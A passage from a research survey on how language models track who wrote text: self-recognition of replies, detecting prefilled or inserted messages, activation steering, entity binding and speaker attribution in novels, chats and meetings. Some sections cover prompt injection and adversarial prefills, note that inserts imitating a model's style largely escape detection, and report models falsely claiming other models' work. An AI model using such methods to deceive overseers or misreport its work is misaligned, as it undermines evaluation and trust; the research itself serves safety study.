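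Li and colleagues give two further arguments that the index is more than formatting. First, installing its values makes a model identify a user message as its own, even though the message contains none of the extra tokens. But those values come from a run that did contain the tokens, so they could still partly reflect the formatting. Second, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have an index although their templates add nothing to assistant messages. This shows that an index can form without the extra tokens, but neither model recognises its own messages.

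In the main experiment, all seven models that recognise their own messages have templates that put extra tokens before the assistant's text. Gemma-4-31B is the best evidence that recognition is possible without these tokens, since its template adds none and it recognised its messages when they followed a user's request. Extra tokens are also not enough for recognition, since the ERNIE-4.5 template wraps assistant text in response tags but the model has no index.

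An empty reasoning block reliably marks an assistant message in ordinary use, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on it. But an operator can switch the block off with a template option, and Qwen3.8-27B then loses most of its ability to recognise those of its messages that contain no reasoning. Adding the same block to a user message would test whether the model can also mistake that message for its own.

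### A conjecture about training

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, so architecture alone does not produce one. Li and colleagues conjecture that the self-index forms when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own text from text that comes from outside. Their example is reinforcement learning in an agent *harness*, the program that assembles a model's input and carries out its outputs. An agent that distinguishes its own records from tool results should act better and earn more reward. They have not tested this, and suggest comparing versions of a model from before and after such training.

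Differences in the templates complicate the comparison between Qwen generations. The two older models have no empty block before earlier replies. When Qwen3.8-27B also lacks the block and does not reason, it has the index in 9 layers, similar to the older models' 6 and 13. Training probably still matters, since Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning claims 63% of its messages even without the block, while the older models claim 0% and 2%.

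A related ability may not require agent training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, but before any reinforcement learning, OLMo-3-32B began to respond differently to text it had actually generated. The self-index, however, concerns the assigned author rather than the actual one.

### Why style can still win

These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who found that style usually outweighs the tag. Both teams studied gpt-oss-20b. In the study above, the model identified 78% of the messages with an assistant tag as its own, and none of the others. In Ye and colleagues' study, user messages still scored 87.6% on Userness when placed inside a tool result.

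The difference comes from the cues in the text. Li and colleagues use the same neutral text under every tag, so only the tag varies, while Ye and colleagues use text whose style conflicts with its tag. Suppose the assistant tag shifts an activation by 2 along some direction and the style of a typical reply shifts it by 6. Neutral text with an assistant tag is then always 2 above the same text with a user tag, and the distance ratio detects this every time. But a reply pasted into a user message has a value of 6, compared with 2 for neutral text with a real assistant tag, so the pasted reply looks more like assistant text.

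R_A compares the effects of tags only with one another, so it can't show this. The comparison with ordinary words doesn't settle it either, because changing one word before a passage is a much smaller intervention than writing the whole passage in another role's style.

The two studies also concern different boundaries. The self-index separates the assistant's messages from those of the user and the system. Li and colleagues did not test tool messages. A model could therefore mark its own messages perfectly and still mistake the airline's email for a request from Priya. Li and colleagues write that installing the index creates the kind of confusion that prompt injection exploits. Their claim fits attacks in which the model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning, but not those in which it mistakes a web page for the user.

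Nobody has measured the self-index when style and tag conflict. Edelman and colleagues fooled Qwen3.5-27B with both misleading content and imitated markers, but that model has no self-index. A better test would put gpt-oss-20b's genuine replies in user messages and users' requests in assistant messages. If the index followed the tags while the role probe followed the style, the model would contain a record of the tags that the probe doesn't detect. If both followed the style, the index would identify the model's own messages only when the wording doesn't suggest another author.

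## Can a model tell text it really wrote from text put in its mouth?

The self-index follows the role tag, so it can't show when someone else wrote an assistant message. A developer, tester or attacker can prefill the start of a reply or insert a whole earlier one. Safety researchers often do this to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself, such as halfway through a harmful task. If the model can tell that the text isn't its own, its reaction may not reliably predict how it would respond to its own mistakes.

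### What could give an inserted reply away

Suppose someone adds "Done, I've cancelled the Thursday booking!" to Priya's conversation as an earlier reply from her assistant. The model might have three clues that it didn't write this. The style might be wrong, if the assistant never uses exclamation marks. The reply might also be one the model was very unlikely to give, perhaps because Priya had only asked for a summary. The model could also compare the reply with its own earlier activations, because the activations just before an assistant message begins contain a prediction of what comes next, and later tokens can attend to them.

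All three cues depend on a gap between what the model would have written and what the other author wrote. Let p(x) be the model's probability of writing a text x at that point, and q(x) the other author's. By Bayes' rule,

odds(inserted, given x) = odds(inserted) × q(x) / p(x).

If a tester picks "bread" at random from a list of 50 words, and the model would have said it once in 10,000 times, the odds that the tester wrote it rise by a factor of (1/50) / (1/10,000) = 200. If the other author imitates the model perfectly, q equals p and the text is no evidence of who wrote it. The activations don't help in that case, because a model computes the same activations for the same string whoever typed it. A model that sees only its context can therefore never be certain that it wrote a passage, and can at best judge whether it would have written such a passage there.

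### Recognising its own style

Research on this ability began with finished texts. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of other models and people at better than chance. According to *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), they also linked this ability to *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than that of others.

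Later results conflicted. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on texts that any of the ten might have written. Most models scored below 90%, which they could have reached by always answering "no, I didn't write this", although most of them rarely claimed a text. When they had to name the model that wrote a text, they did little better than guessing.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on replies to 250 prompts, varying whether a model saw one reply or two side by side, and whether the replies were in a user message or assistant messages. Models did better with two replies, and better when the replies were in a user message.

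St. Amand and colleagues also found that models tend to identify the better text as their own. When models compared two replies, the rate at which they recognised their own correlated closely with the rate at which they preferred it (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of task). Accuracy was close to perfect against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones, whose replies the models mistook for their own. Quality explains only part of the result, since most models remained somewhat better than chance when the researchers estimated their accuracy against an equally strong model.

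The test closest to prefilling shows a model a single reply in an assistant message. The model wrote the reply in only half of the cases, so the role tag doesn't reveal the author. If the other replies come from an equally strong model, quality doesn't help either. Estimated accuracy in that case was within five percentage points of guessing for all 12 models in the analysis.

Newer models recognise style much better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked models which company's AI had written a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from eight other companies. Naming a company is easier than naming an exact model, so this does not directly contradict the 2025 result.

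A model doesn't need special knowledge of its own writing to identify who wrote a text. Claude can identify GPT's texts as well as Claude's, and Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the people who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. A model that correctly attributes a text to itself may be using the same skill, along with its knowledge of which model it is.

### An authorship vector in Llama-3-8B

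Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for the internal basis of such judgments in a small model. They had it summarise articles or continue texts, then asked it whether it or a human had written the result. With two texts to compare, the model recognised its own in all four datasets, partly because its texts were usually longer. After the researchers equalised the lengths, it could still tell its texts from human ones, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from those of other chat models.

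When shown one text at a time, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human's in 57.2%, 61.0%, 52.3% and 65.8% of cases. The 52.3% figure is not reliably above chance. The base model, which had no chat training, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the model was identifying whatever text it found most predictable as its own. This strategy would have worked very well in one dataset, where the model's own text was more predictable to it than the human text in 99% of pairs. Yet its judgments there were almost unrelated to predictability (correlation −0.04). Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the model learned during chat training what its own output looks like. It could equally have learned what chat models' output looks like in general, since it was poor at telling its own texts from those of other chat models.

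To find a direction for authorship, the researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, each with one text by the model and one by a human, and averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two. They then removed the parts of the resulting vector linked to answering "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", and to words such as "I" and "he". Adding the remaining vector around layers 14 to 16 made the model claim to have written every text, including a news report about election lawsuits. Subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them.

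Removing the vector from the activations just before the answer lowered how often the model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the unedited model seems to rely on it. On an unrelated yes-or-no task, removing the vector had no effect, and adding it did not make the model agree more often. The researchers also applied the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged and left the answer position unchanged. This changed the model's verdict as well, even when it had to choose between two texts.

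The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. The vector therefore appears to link a chat assistant's usual style with the answer "I wrote this". It can control what the model says about authorship, but it contains no record of the model writing the text.

### Checking a word against earlier activations

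Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model uses its earlier states. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude models usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then ran the conversation again and added a vector for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The vector was the model's activations when asked to talk about bread, minus the average for other words. This time, Claude Opus 4.1's answers often described the word as intended, and sometimes included a made-up reason for it.

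The experiment used 50 sentence-word pairs and measured how often the model disowned the word. Lindsey compared this rate with two baselines, one with no added vector and one with a vector for a different word, and counted only how far it fell below the lower of the two. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops among nine Claude models, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Adding the vector after the inserted word, during the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The model could still copy out the sentence, so the vector had not simply overwritten the text.

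The model's answer therefore depends on activations from before the reply, not only on how odd the word looks afterwards. It is less clear whether those activations are a stored intention. The added vector changes how the model represents the sentence, so the model might work out only when asked which word the altered sentence would have prompted. Lindsey allows for possibilities between recomputing the answer and recalling it. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, which suggests that the model uses something more processed than the raw words.

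The ability is also unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept added to its activations, and it succeeded only about 20% of the time even at the best settings. In the "bread" test, the edited model incorrectly reported that it had chosen the word. The model checks whether a word fits its earlier state, which usually but not always shows who wrote the word.

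### Comparing a reply with a plan

G. and Lindsey made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B, where they could edit the activations more precisely. If a user asks this model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it has usually chosen a food before it writes a word. The researchers started its reply with "Haggis is" and asked it to report, after answering, whether someone else had written the beginning. They took these words from the model's own response to a request to describe haggis, so the style was its own. On the five topics where short inserts reliably triggered detection, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

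The researchers then replaced what the model had stored about the user's message with what it stores when the user asks about haggis. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. In each of the eight topics tested with the reverse edit, making it at one or more intervention points led the model to disown answers it had written. The edits worked even after the reply was complete, so the model makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

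This is good evidence that the model compares the reply with information stored at the user's message. But the edit replaces everything stored there, including the question. The model may then process the conversation as if the user had asked about haggis, and "Haggis is" would be an obvious way to begin an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish a plan for the reply from a memory of the request.

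G. and Lindsey also found a sign of recognition that needs no question. They measured the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions by their entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The advantage was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when log is the natural logarithm) at about 70 billion.

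To test whether this effect also produces the explicit verdict, G. and Lindsey split the effect of their edit into two parts, one along the directions that represent surprise and entropy and one containing everything else. The first part left the verdict unchanged and the second reproduced the whole effect, so a model can react to its own text through one mechanism and report on it through another.

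### Detection rates and false alarms

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with eight models. They collected harmless questions such as "indie games or blockbuster games?" and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't choose. The insert was either reasoning, the first words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the main test, the model itself had written these inserts after being told to argue for that option.

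The team measured *detection*, which means that the model, when asked, answers that some of its text was not its own. They also measured *resistance*, which means that the model's final answer moves away from the inserted position. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the inserts, depending on their kind, and never flagged an untouched reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected far more, including 89% of the inserted reasoning, with false alarms on 2.6% of untouched answers and 4.0% of untouched earlier replies. The highest false-alarm rate was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash on reasoning. Four other models had almost no false alarms but also detected almost nothing.

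Detection and resistance were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.08). When the insert was an earlier reply, Opus 4.5 resisted it without detecting it in 28% of trials, and detected it without resisting in 4%. On questions about ethics and its own alignment, its resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its detection fell to about chance. It treated the inserted position as a leading question or as its own error. So a model can abandon an inserted view because it disagrees, without recognising that someone else wrote that view.

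*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for harmful replies. Ten open-weight models claimed on average to have intended 27.3% of the replies that testers had forced by inserting text, and none was reliable. The models disowned the other replies largely by reasoning about safety and refusal, inferring that they hadn't meant a harmful reply because they normally refuse such requests.

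The results depend heavily on how the model is asked. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before its verdict, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning (the average of its accuracy on inserted and untouched text) rose from 72% to 96%. Warning it in advance raised detection by 24 to 28 points, but also made it change its mind after 12% of its untouched earlier replies, up from 1%.

In a separate test, 14 models continued conversations in which the team had replaced an assistant message. Without prompting, each model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished replaced messages from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80, while GPT-4o scored 0.43, worse than guessing. The tested models had not written the original messages either, so this test measures whether a model can tell if a message fits the messages around it, not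 whether it recognises its own writing.

Realistic agent records contain further misleading cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful programming work as its own and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Some models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, but Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. The test software had added hidden tags to some messages by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 points on one set of chats.

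A model's explanation is not a reliable guide to how it recognised inserted text. In 97% of the analysed cases where Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, it mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible thinking tag. But the published examples of its untouched replies contain the same tag, so the tag alone is unlikely to explain why it disowned the inserted reasoning and accepted the untouched replies.

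### Authorship or a familiar style?

The clearest way to test the role of style is to make the inserted text more like the model's own writing. Wang and colleagues did this by showing the model five of its own ordinary replies when it wrote the inserts. The inserts still argued for the option the model doesn't choose.

| Model and kind of insert | Detection, ordinary insert | Detection, insert modelled on its own replies |
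|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, start of answer | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier reply | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 89% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, start of answer | 66% | 3% |

The near-total collapse in detection suggests that these models relied mostly on style. If they had compared the inserts with the answers they had been about to give, they should still have caught many of them. Having another model rephrase the inserts multiplied the Claude models' odds of detection by about 5 to 23 but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Relying on style would also leave models open to text that imitates them well, much as gpt-oss-20b's activations represent untagged text in a reasoning style as reasoning.

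The haggis experiment shows that Llama-3.1-70B can do more than recognise its own style, at least with short inserts on a few topics. The inserted words were the model's own, and only the topic was out of place. As a control, both experiments use text that the model wrote for a different request. This separates familiarity with a style from a check against earlier states, because a model that only recognises its style will accept such text, while one that consults its earlier states can reject it.

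A model may pass this test just by detecting that the text is unlike what it would usually write. To tell whether it can recognize its own writing even when the text is unusual, researchers would also need to test it on replies that it did write but was unlikely to. They could sample many replies to the same question, keep the rare odd ones, and ask the model whether it wrote them. The argument from Bayes' rule implies that it should deny writing some of them, because nothing in its context records that it chose the odd word.

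## Keeping named speakers apart in group conversations and long documents

A role tag names the source of a whole message, so it doesn't help when one message contains several people's words. Suppose Priya pastes in a group chat in which Dana suggests the train, Omar the plane and Lena the car, with the speaker's name at the start of each line. If Priya asks what Omar suggested, the model has to link Omar to the plane, not just register that the chat mentions both. Researchers call this *binding*. The same problem arises with the characters in a novel, or with several people who share one assistant.

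### How a statement becomes attached to a name

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both halves of a pair a matching label, which they call a *binding ID*. In Priya's chat, "Omar" and "plane" would both receive ID 2. The label is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

activation at "Omar" = f(Omar) + b(2)

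activation at "plane" = g(plane) + c(2)

Here f and g encode the words, and b and c encode the label. The vectors b(2) and c(2) don't have to be equal, as long as later layers match them. When a question mentions Omar, the model selects the suggestion whose label matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B with pairs of sentences, such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand." From 500 samples, they estimated the average difference between the labels of the first and second countries. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the labels without changing the countries. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the text.

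| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model give each person the other's city. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs because the labels matched again. The words and their order never changed, so the model must have been using the labels.

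Two labels can also be too similar for the model to tell apart. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with vectors they chose, the model reliably kept the pairs apart if the vectors were far from each other. If the vectors were close, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. In a chat, a model with this problem could identify both suggestions, the train and the plane, but not who made which.

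Labels from one task often work in another. On a version with three pairs, where guessing scores 33%, the model reached 88% with the task's own labels and between 71% and 87% with labels from three other tasks. It reached only 47% with labels from a fourth task, whose attributes were several tokens long, as nearly all chat messages are.

Within a sentence, a model also has to keep track of who did what to whom. "Omar corrected Dana" and "Dana corrected Omar" contain the same words. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested a formula for such cases. It represents a sentence as a linear transformation of

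Σ f_i ⊗ r_i,

where f_i stands for a word, r_i for its grammatical position, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. "Omar" as subject therefore leaves a different trace from "Omar" as object. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models' activations at the final full stop. Zhang and McCoy's other test used sequences of six numbers in small recurrent networks. Neither test contains speakers or dialogue, so the results don't show that models store conversations in this form.

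### How a question retrieves the link

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) followed the retrieval through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found a pattern they call a *lookback*, in which the model copies a label to two places and later uses one copy to find the other. In Priya's chat, with suggestions instead of drinks, a lookback would work as follows, with layer numbers taken from the story experiments.

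1. The model numbers the names and the suggestions in order of appearance. Omar is name 2 and the plane is suggestion 2 (layers 20 to 34).
2. Attention copies Omar's number to the position of "plane", which now holds both "name 2" and "suggestion 2" (layers 33 to 38).
3. When the question mentions Omar, attention carries "name 2" to the last token before the answer (by layer 34).
4. From there, attention finds the earlier position that also holds "name 2" and brings back "suggestion 2", which the last token holds in layers 34 to 52.
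5. Attention uses "suggestion 2" to return to the same position and fetch the word "plane" (layers 52 to 56).

If this account is right, the last token should at some stage hold the number of the answer but not yet the answer itself. Prakash and colleagues tested this with two stories. In one, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In the other, the characters appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is the first drink, tea. They copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activation must have encoded "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

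A conversation can also include private messages, so Omar may not know what Dana wrote to Lena. When a story stated that one character could see what the other did, the model used another lookback, between layers 24 and 31, to retrieve information about the observed character. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information it retrieved.

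Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how retrieval works when it succeeds but don't explain what goes wrong when a model names the wrong person.

### What changes as the number of names grows

A model that has to separate only two names can manage with "first" and "second". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of 3 to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer:

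- **Positional:** the model looks for a place in the list, such as the second group.
- **Lexical:** it looks for the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Omar".
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because a token can't attend to later tokens. The model processes "Omar" before "plane", so it can't store Omar's suggestion at the "Omar" token. To answer "Who suggested the plane?", it needs a pointer from "plane" back to "Omar". Consistent with this, the models relied mainly on reflexive retrieval when the answer came first in its group and on lexical retrieval when it came last.

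In ordinary text, the three mechanisms give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activation from one text into another. In the receiving text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer in the receiving text.

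| What the copied activation refers to | Answer in the receiving text |
|---|---|
| The second position | jam |
| The group containing "Ann" | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups in the list, position determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when the indicated position was at the beginning or end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the indicated position. The effect of position in the middle weakened further as the list got longer.

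Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of group i as

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r],

where p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. If σ is 0.5, the groups next to p receive exp(−2), or about 14%, of the boost that p receives. If σ is 3, they receive about 95%, and position barely separates neighbours at all.

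The similarity between this formula's predictions and Gemma's answer probabilities averaged 0.95, where 1 means identical. A version with only a sharp positional signal scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

The experiment forces the mechanisms to disagree, so the 20% figure does not measure accuracy. When position agreed with one of the other mechanisms, Gemma consistently gave the right answer. An imprecise position signal therefore does little harm as long as another signal is strong.

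Long texts can weaken the other signals too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. As the text grew, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional one gained slightly but became less precise. At the greatest length, the first half of the list retained almost no positional information, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may explain the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which models overlook material in the middle of a long context.

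Each name in these lists appears in only one group, but a participant in a group chat usually writes many messages. A single position, such as "the second message", then no longer identifies Omar, while his name appears again every time he writes. This repetition could make position less useful and names more useful for telling speakers apart.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

A model might also organise a conversation by whose turn it is, instead of by name or order. Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of emotion provide evidence of this. Researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each party's emotion independently. They measured how the model represented each party's emotion during that party's turns and during the other's.

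Claude's representation of the human's emotion during the human's turns resembled its representation of the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. Its representation of the other party's emotion was also similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion were nearly at right angles. These results are evidence against Claude keeping one record for the human and another for the assistant, because its representation of the human's sadness should then look similar throughout the dialogue.

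These representations therefore depend on whose turn it is rather than on a fixed identity. The pattern remained when the researchers renamed the parties "Person 1" and "Person 2", so it isn't specific to the assistant. The self-index, by contrast, distinguishes the assistant's messages from everyone else's, though it concerns role tags and was found in different models.

Two categories are enough for two speakers. But during Lena's line in Priya's chat, Dana and Omar are both "the other speaker", so the model needs another way to tell them apart. It could do this by binding information to names. In sentences about two people with different emotions, a later reference to one person reactivated that person's emotion and not the other's.

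The researchers also looked for a signal of a character's emotional state at every token. Their trained classifier did fairly well on their invented dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded only weakly and to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that the model may store the state at earlier positions and retrieve it through attention when needed, much like a lookback. It may also store the state in a form that a linear probe can't read.

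### Wrong speakers in novels

The binding experiments use short texts built from templates, while most measurements of attribution errors come from novels, long chats and recorded meetings. None of the error studies below traces a mistake to a blurred position or a pair of similar labels, so the idea that these mechanisms cause the mistakes is an inference from the two sets of studies.

The most precise error rates come from fiction. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) used 22 English novels in which people had identified the speakers of more than 35,000 quotations. They compared Llama-3-8B, which names the speakers of all the quotations in a passage, with ModernBERT, a smaller model they trained for the task. The table gives the percentage of quotations attributed to the wrong speaker.

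| Model and length of passage | Narrator names the speaker | Narrator uses a pronoun or description | Narrator doesn't mention the speaker | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 4,096 tokens | 5.1% | 6.9% | 18.2% | 10.2% |
| ModernBERT, 500 tokens | 1.2% | 8.4% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| ModernBERT, 1,000 tokens | 1.1% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| ModernBERT, 2,000 tokens | 0.7% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 5.5% |

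A missing name matters much more than the length of the passage. Llama's error rate is more than three times as high when the narrator doesn't mention the speaker as when the narrator names them. Longer passages help ModernBERT, presumably because they are more likely to include the sentence that reveals who is talking. These passages are short compared with a long agent session, so the trend could reverse at greater lengths.

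The conditions were also favourable, because the models had a correct list of characters and the scores cover only characters who appear at least ten times. On the openings of other books, without such a list, a system built on ModernBERT scored 77.5 out of 100 on a measure of how well it grouped quotations by speaker. The score drops when a system merges two characters or splits one into several.

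Michel and colleagues also looked at how the distance between two character mentions affects ModernBERT's representations of them. They trained one version on single quotations and another on all the quotations in a passage together. In the first version, mentions of different characters became almost as similar as mentions of the same character as the distance grew. The second version kept different characters more distinct. With 2,000-token passages, it also made fewer errors on quotations introduced by a pronoun or description (4.5%, compared with 8.4% for the first version).

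Across the tests, accuracy rose with how clearly ModernBERT separated mentions of the right speaker from mentions of other characters (rank correlation 0.85). Of the results here, this one most closely connects internal separation to errors in natural text. But ModernBERT reads a passage in both directions and had special training, so the result may not carry over to a chat model.

Before that training, ModernBERT already represented mentions of the same character similarly, but it hardly linked quotations to their speakers. Tracking a character through a story and attributing lines to that character therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. But the comparison uses overall similarity between activations, so it could miss a link that occupies only a few directions.

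### Group chats and the memory systems around them

Most chat transcripts label every message, but sometimes a label is missing or doubtful. *Multi-Party Chat* (Wei, Shuster and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can then infer the author from the content. In each chat, three people played fantasy characters. The models received the character descriptions, the conversation so far and a new message without its label. After training on such chats, three models identified the right author in 69%, 82% and 85% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. The models had at most 2.7 billion parameters, so current ones would probably do better.

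A long-running group chat may not fit in a model's context, so assistants often use a memory system that stores information from the conversation and retrieves some of it for each question. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a test of such systems from synthetic group conversations, in which the right answer can depend on who is asking. They conclude that storing the conversations erases features that group memory depends on.

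*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on this test and two others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.6-luna as the language model.

| What the model receives | GroupMemBench | SocialMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages found by keyword search | 46.2% | 30.0% | 56.3% |
| Memories from Mem0, a general memory system | 20.3% | 14.0% | 24.4% |
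| Memories from SpeakerMem-R1 | 42.7% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| The whole conversation | not feasible | 71.3% | not feasible |

These scores measure more than attribution. The questions also test changes over time and reasoning across several messages, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with speakers. It is still informative that Mem0 did worse than keyword search on all three tests. A search returns messages as people wrote them, while a memory system that reduces a chat to facts can lose who stated each one, and no binding mechanism can recover a name that is missing from what the model receives.

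SpeakerMem-R1 stores every message with its speaker's name and keeps separate records for each person and for the group. It did much better than keyword search on SocialMemBench. On GroupMemBench, it did slightly worse than keyword search with GPT-5.6-luna but slightly better with DeepSeek-V4 Flash (47.9% against 44.6%). Giving GPT-5.6-luna the whole conversation worked best where possible, but it still got 29% of the questions wrong.

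There is less evidence on how errors depend on the number of speakers. *Advancing Multi-Party Dialogue Framework with Speaker-ware Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on dialogue from the television series *Friends* wrote gradually worse replies as the number of speakers rose from three to six. But most of its training conversations had three or four speakers, and the decline was notably smaller when each group size had the same amount of training data. The experiment also measured the quality of replies, not how accurately the model matched statements to speakers.

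Conversations with more people also tend to be longer, so the effects of group size and length are hard to separate. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, uses four participants because larger groups led to memory failures that would obscure the results. A test would have to add speakers without adding text to isolate the effect of group size.

### Merged and divided speakers

Attribution in a recorded meeting can fail before a language model reads the transcript. Speech software first has to group the words by voice, and it can label two people as one speaker or one person as two.

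Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested whether such software recognises the same people from one meeting to the next. They used a score based on the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count wrong, missing and added words, and N is the number of words people actually said. An ordinary version of the score matches the software's speakers to the real ones afresh in each meeting. Their version uses a single matching for all the meetings.

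The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose Dana says 50 words in each of two meetings, and the software transcribes them perfectly but treats her as a new person in the second. The ordinary score is 0%. Under the single matching, the second meeting has 50 words missing from Dana and 50 extra words attributed to a new speaker, so the score is (0 + 50 + 50) / 100 = 100%.

Vispute and colleagues tested eight systems on 129 office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and recordings of dinner parties. The lowest average error rate was 47.1%, from a system made by their own company, Foyer, and the next lowest was 54.8%. These rates include misheard words and can count a speaker's words twice when a system splits that speaker in two, as in the example, so they do not mean that half the words had the wrong name. But a language model that reads such a transcript can match every statement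 to its label and, when a label is wrong, still attribute the statement to the wrong person.

Merging can also happen when several people talk to one assistant. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that process speech directly. One person tells the assistant a secret, and later either the same person or someone else asks about it. In the harder tasks, the assistant should answer only the first person. Most of the open-source models scored close to 50%, about what a model would score if it ignored who was asking and either always revealed the secret or always withheld it.

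That result alone doesn't show whether the models failed to distinguish the voices or failed to act on the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest, based on further experiments, that the models have particular trouble handling conversational context.

### Quoted words and the person who passes them on

Suppose Dana writes in the group chat that Omar has agreed to pay for the car. Dana is reporting what Omar said. An assistant could wrongly attribute the promise to Dana, or it could record Omar's promise as fact when the only evidence is Dana's message.

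Zheng and colleagues handle this by storing two names with each record. The *source* is the person who gave the information, and the *owner* is the person it concerns. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. A memory system that stored only one name per record would lose the other.

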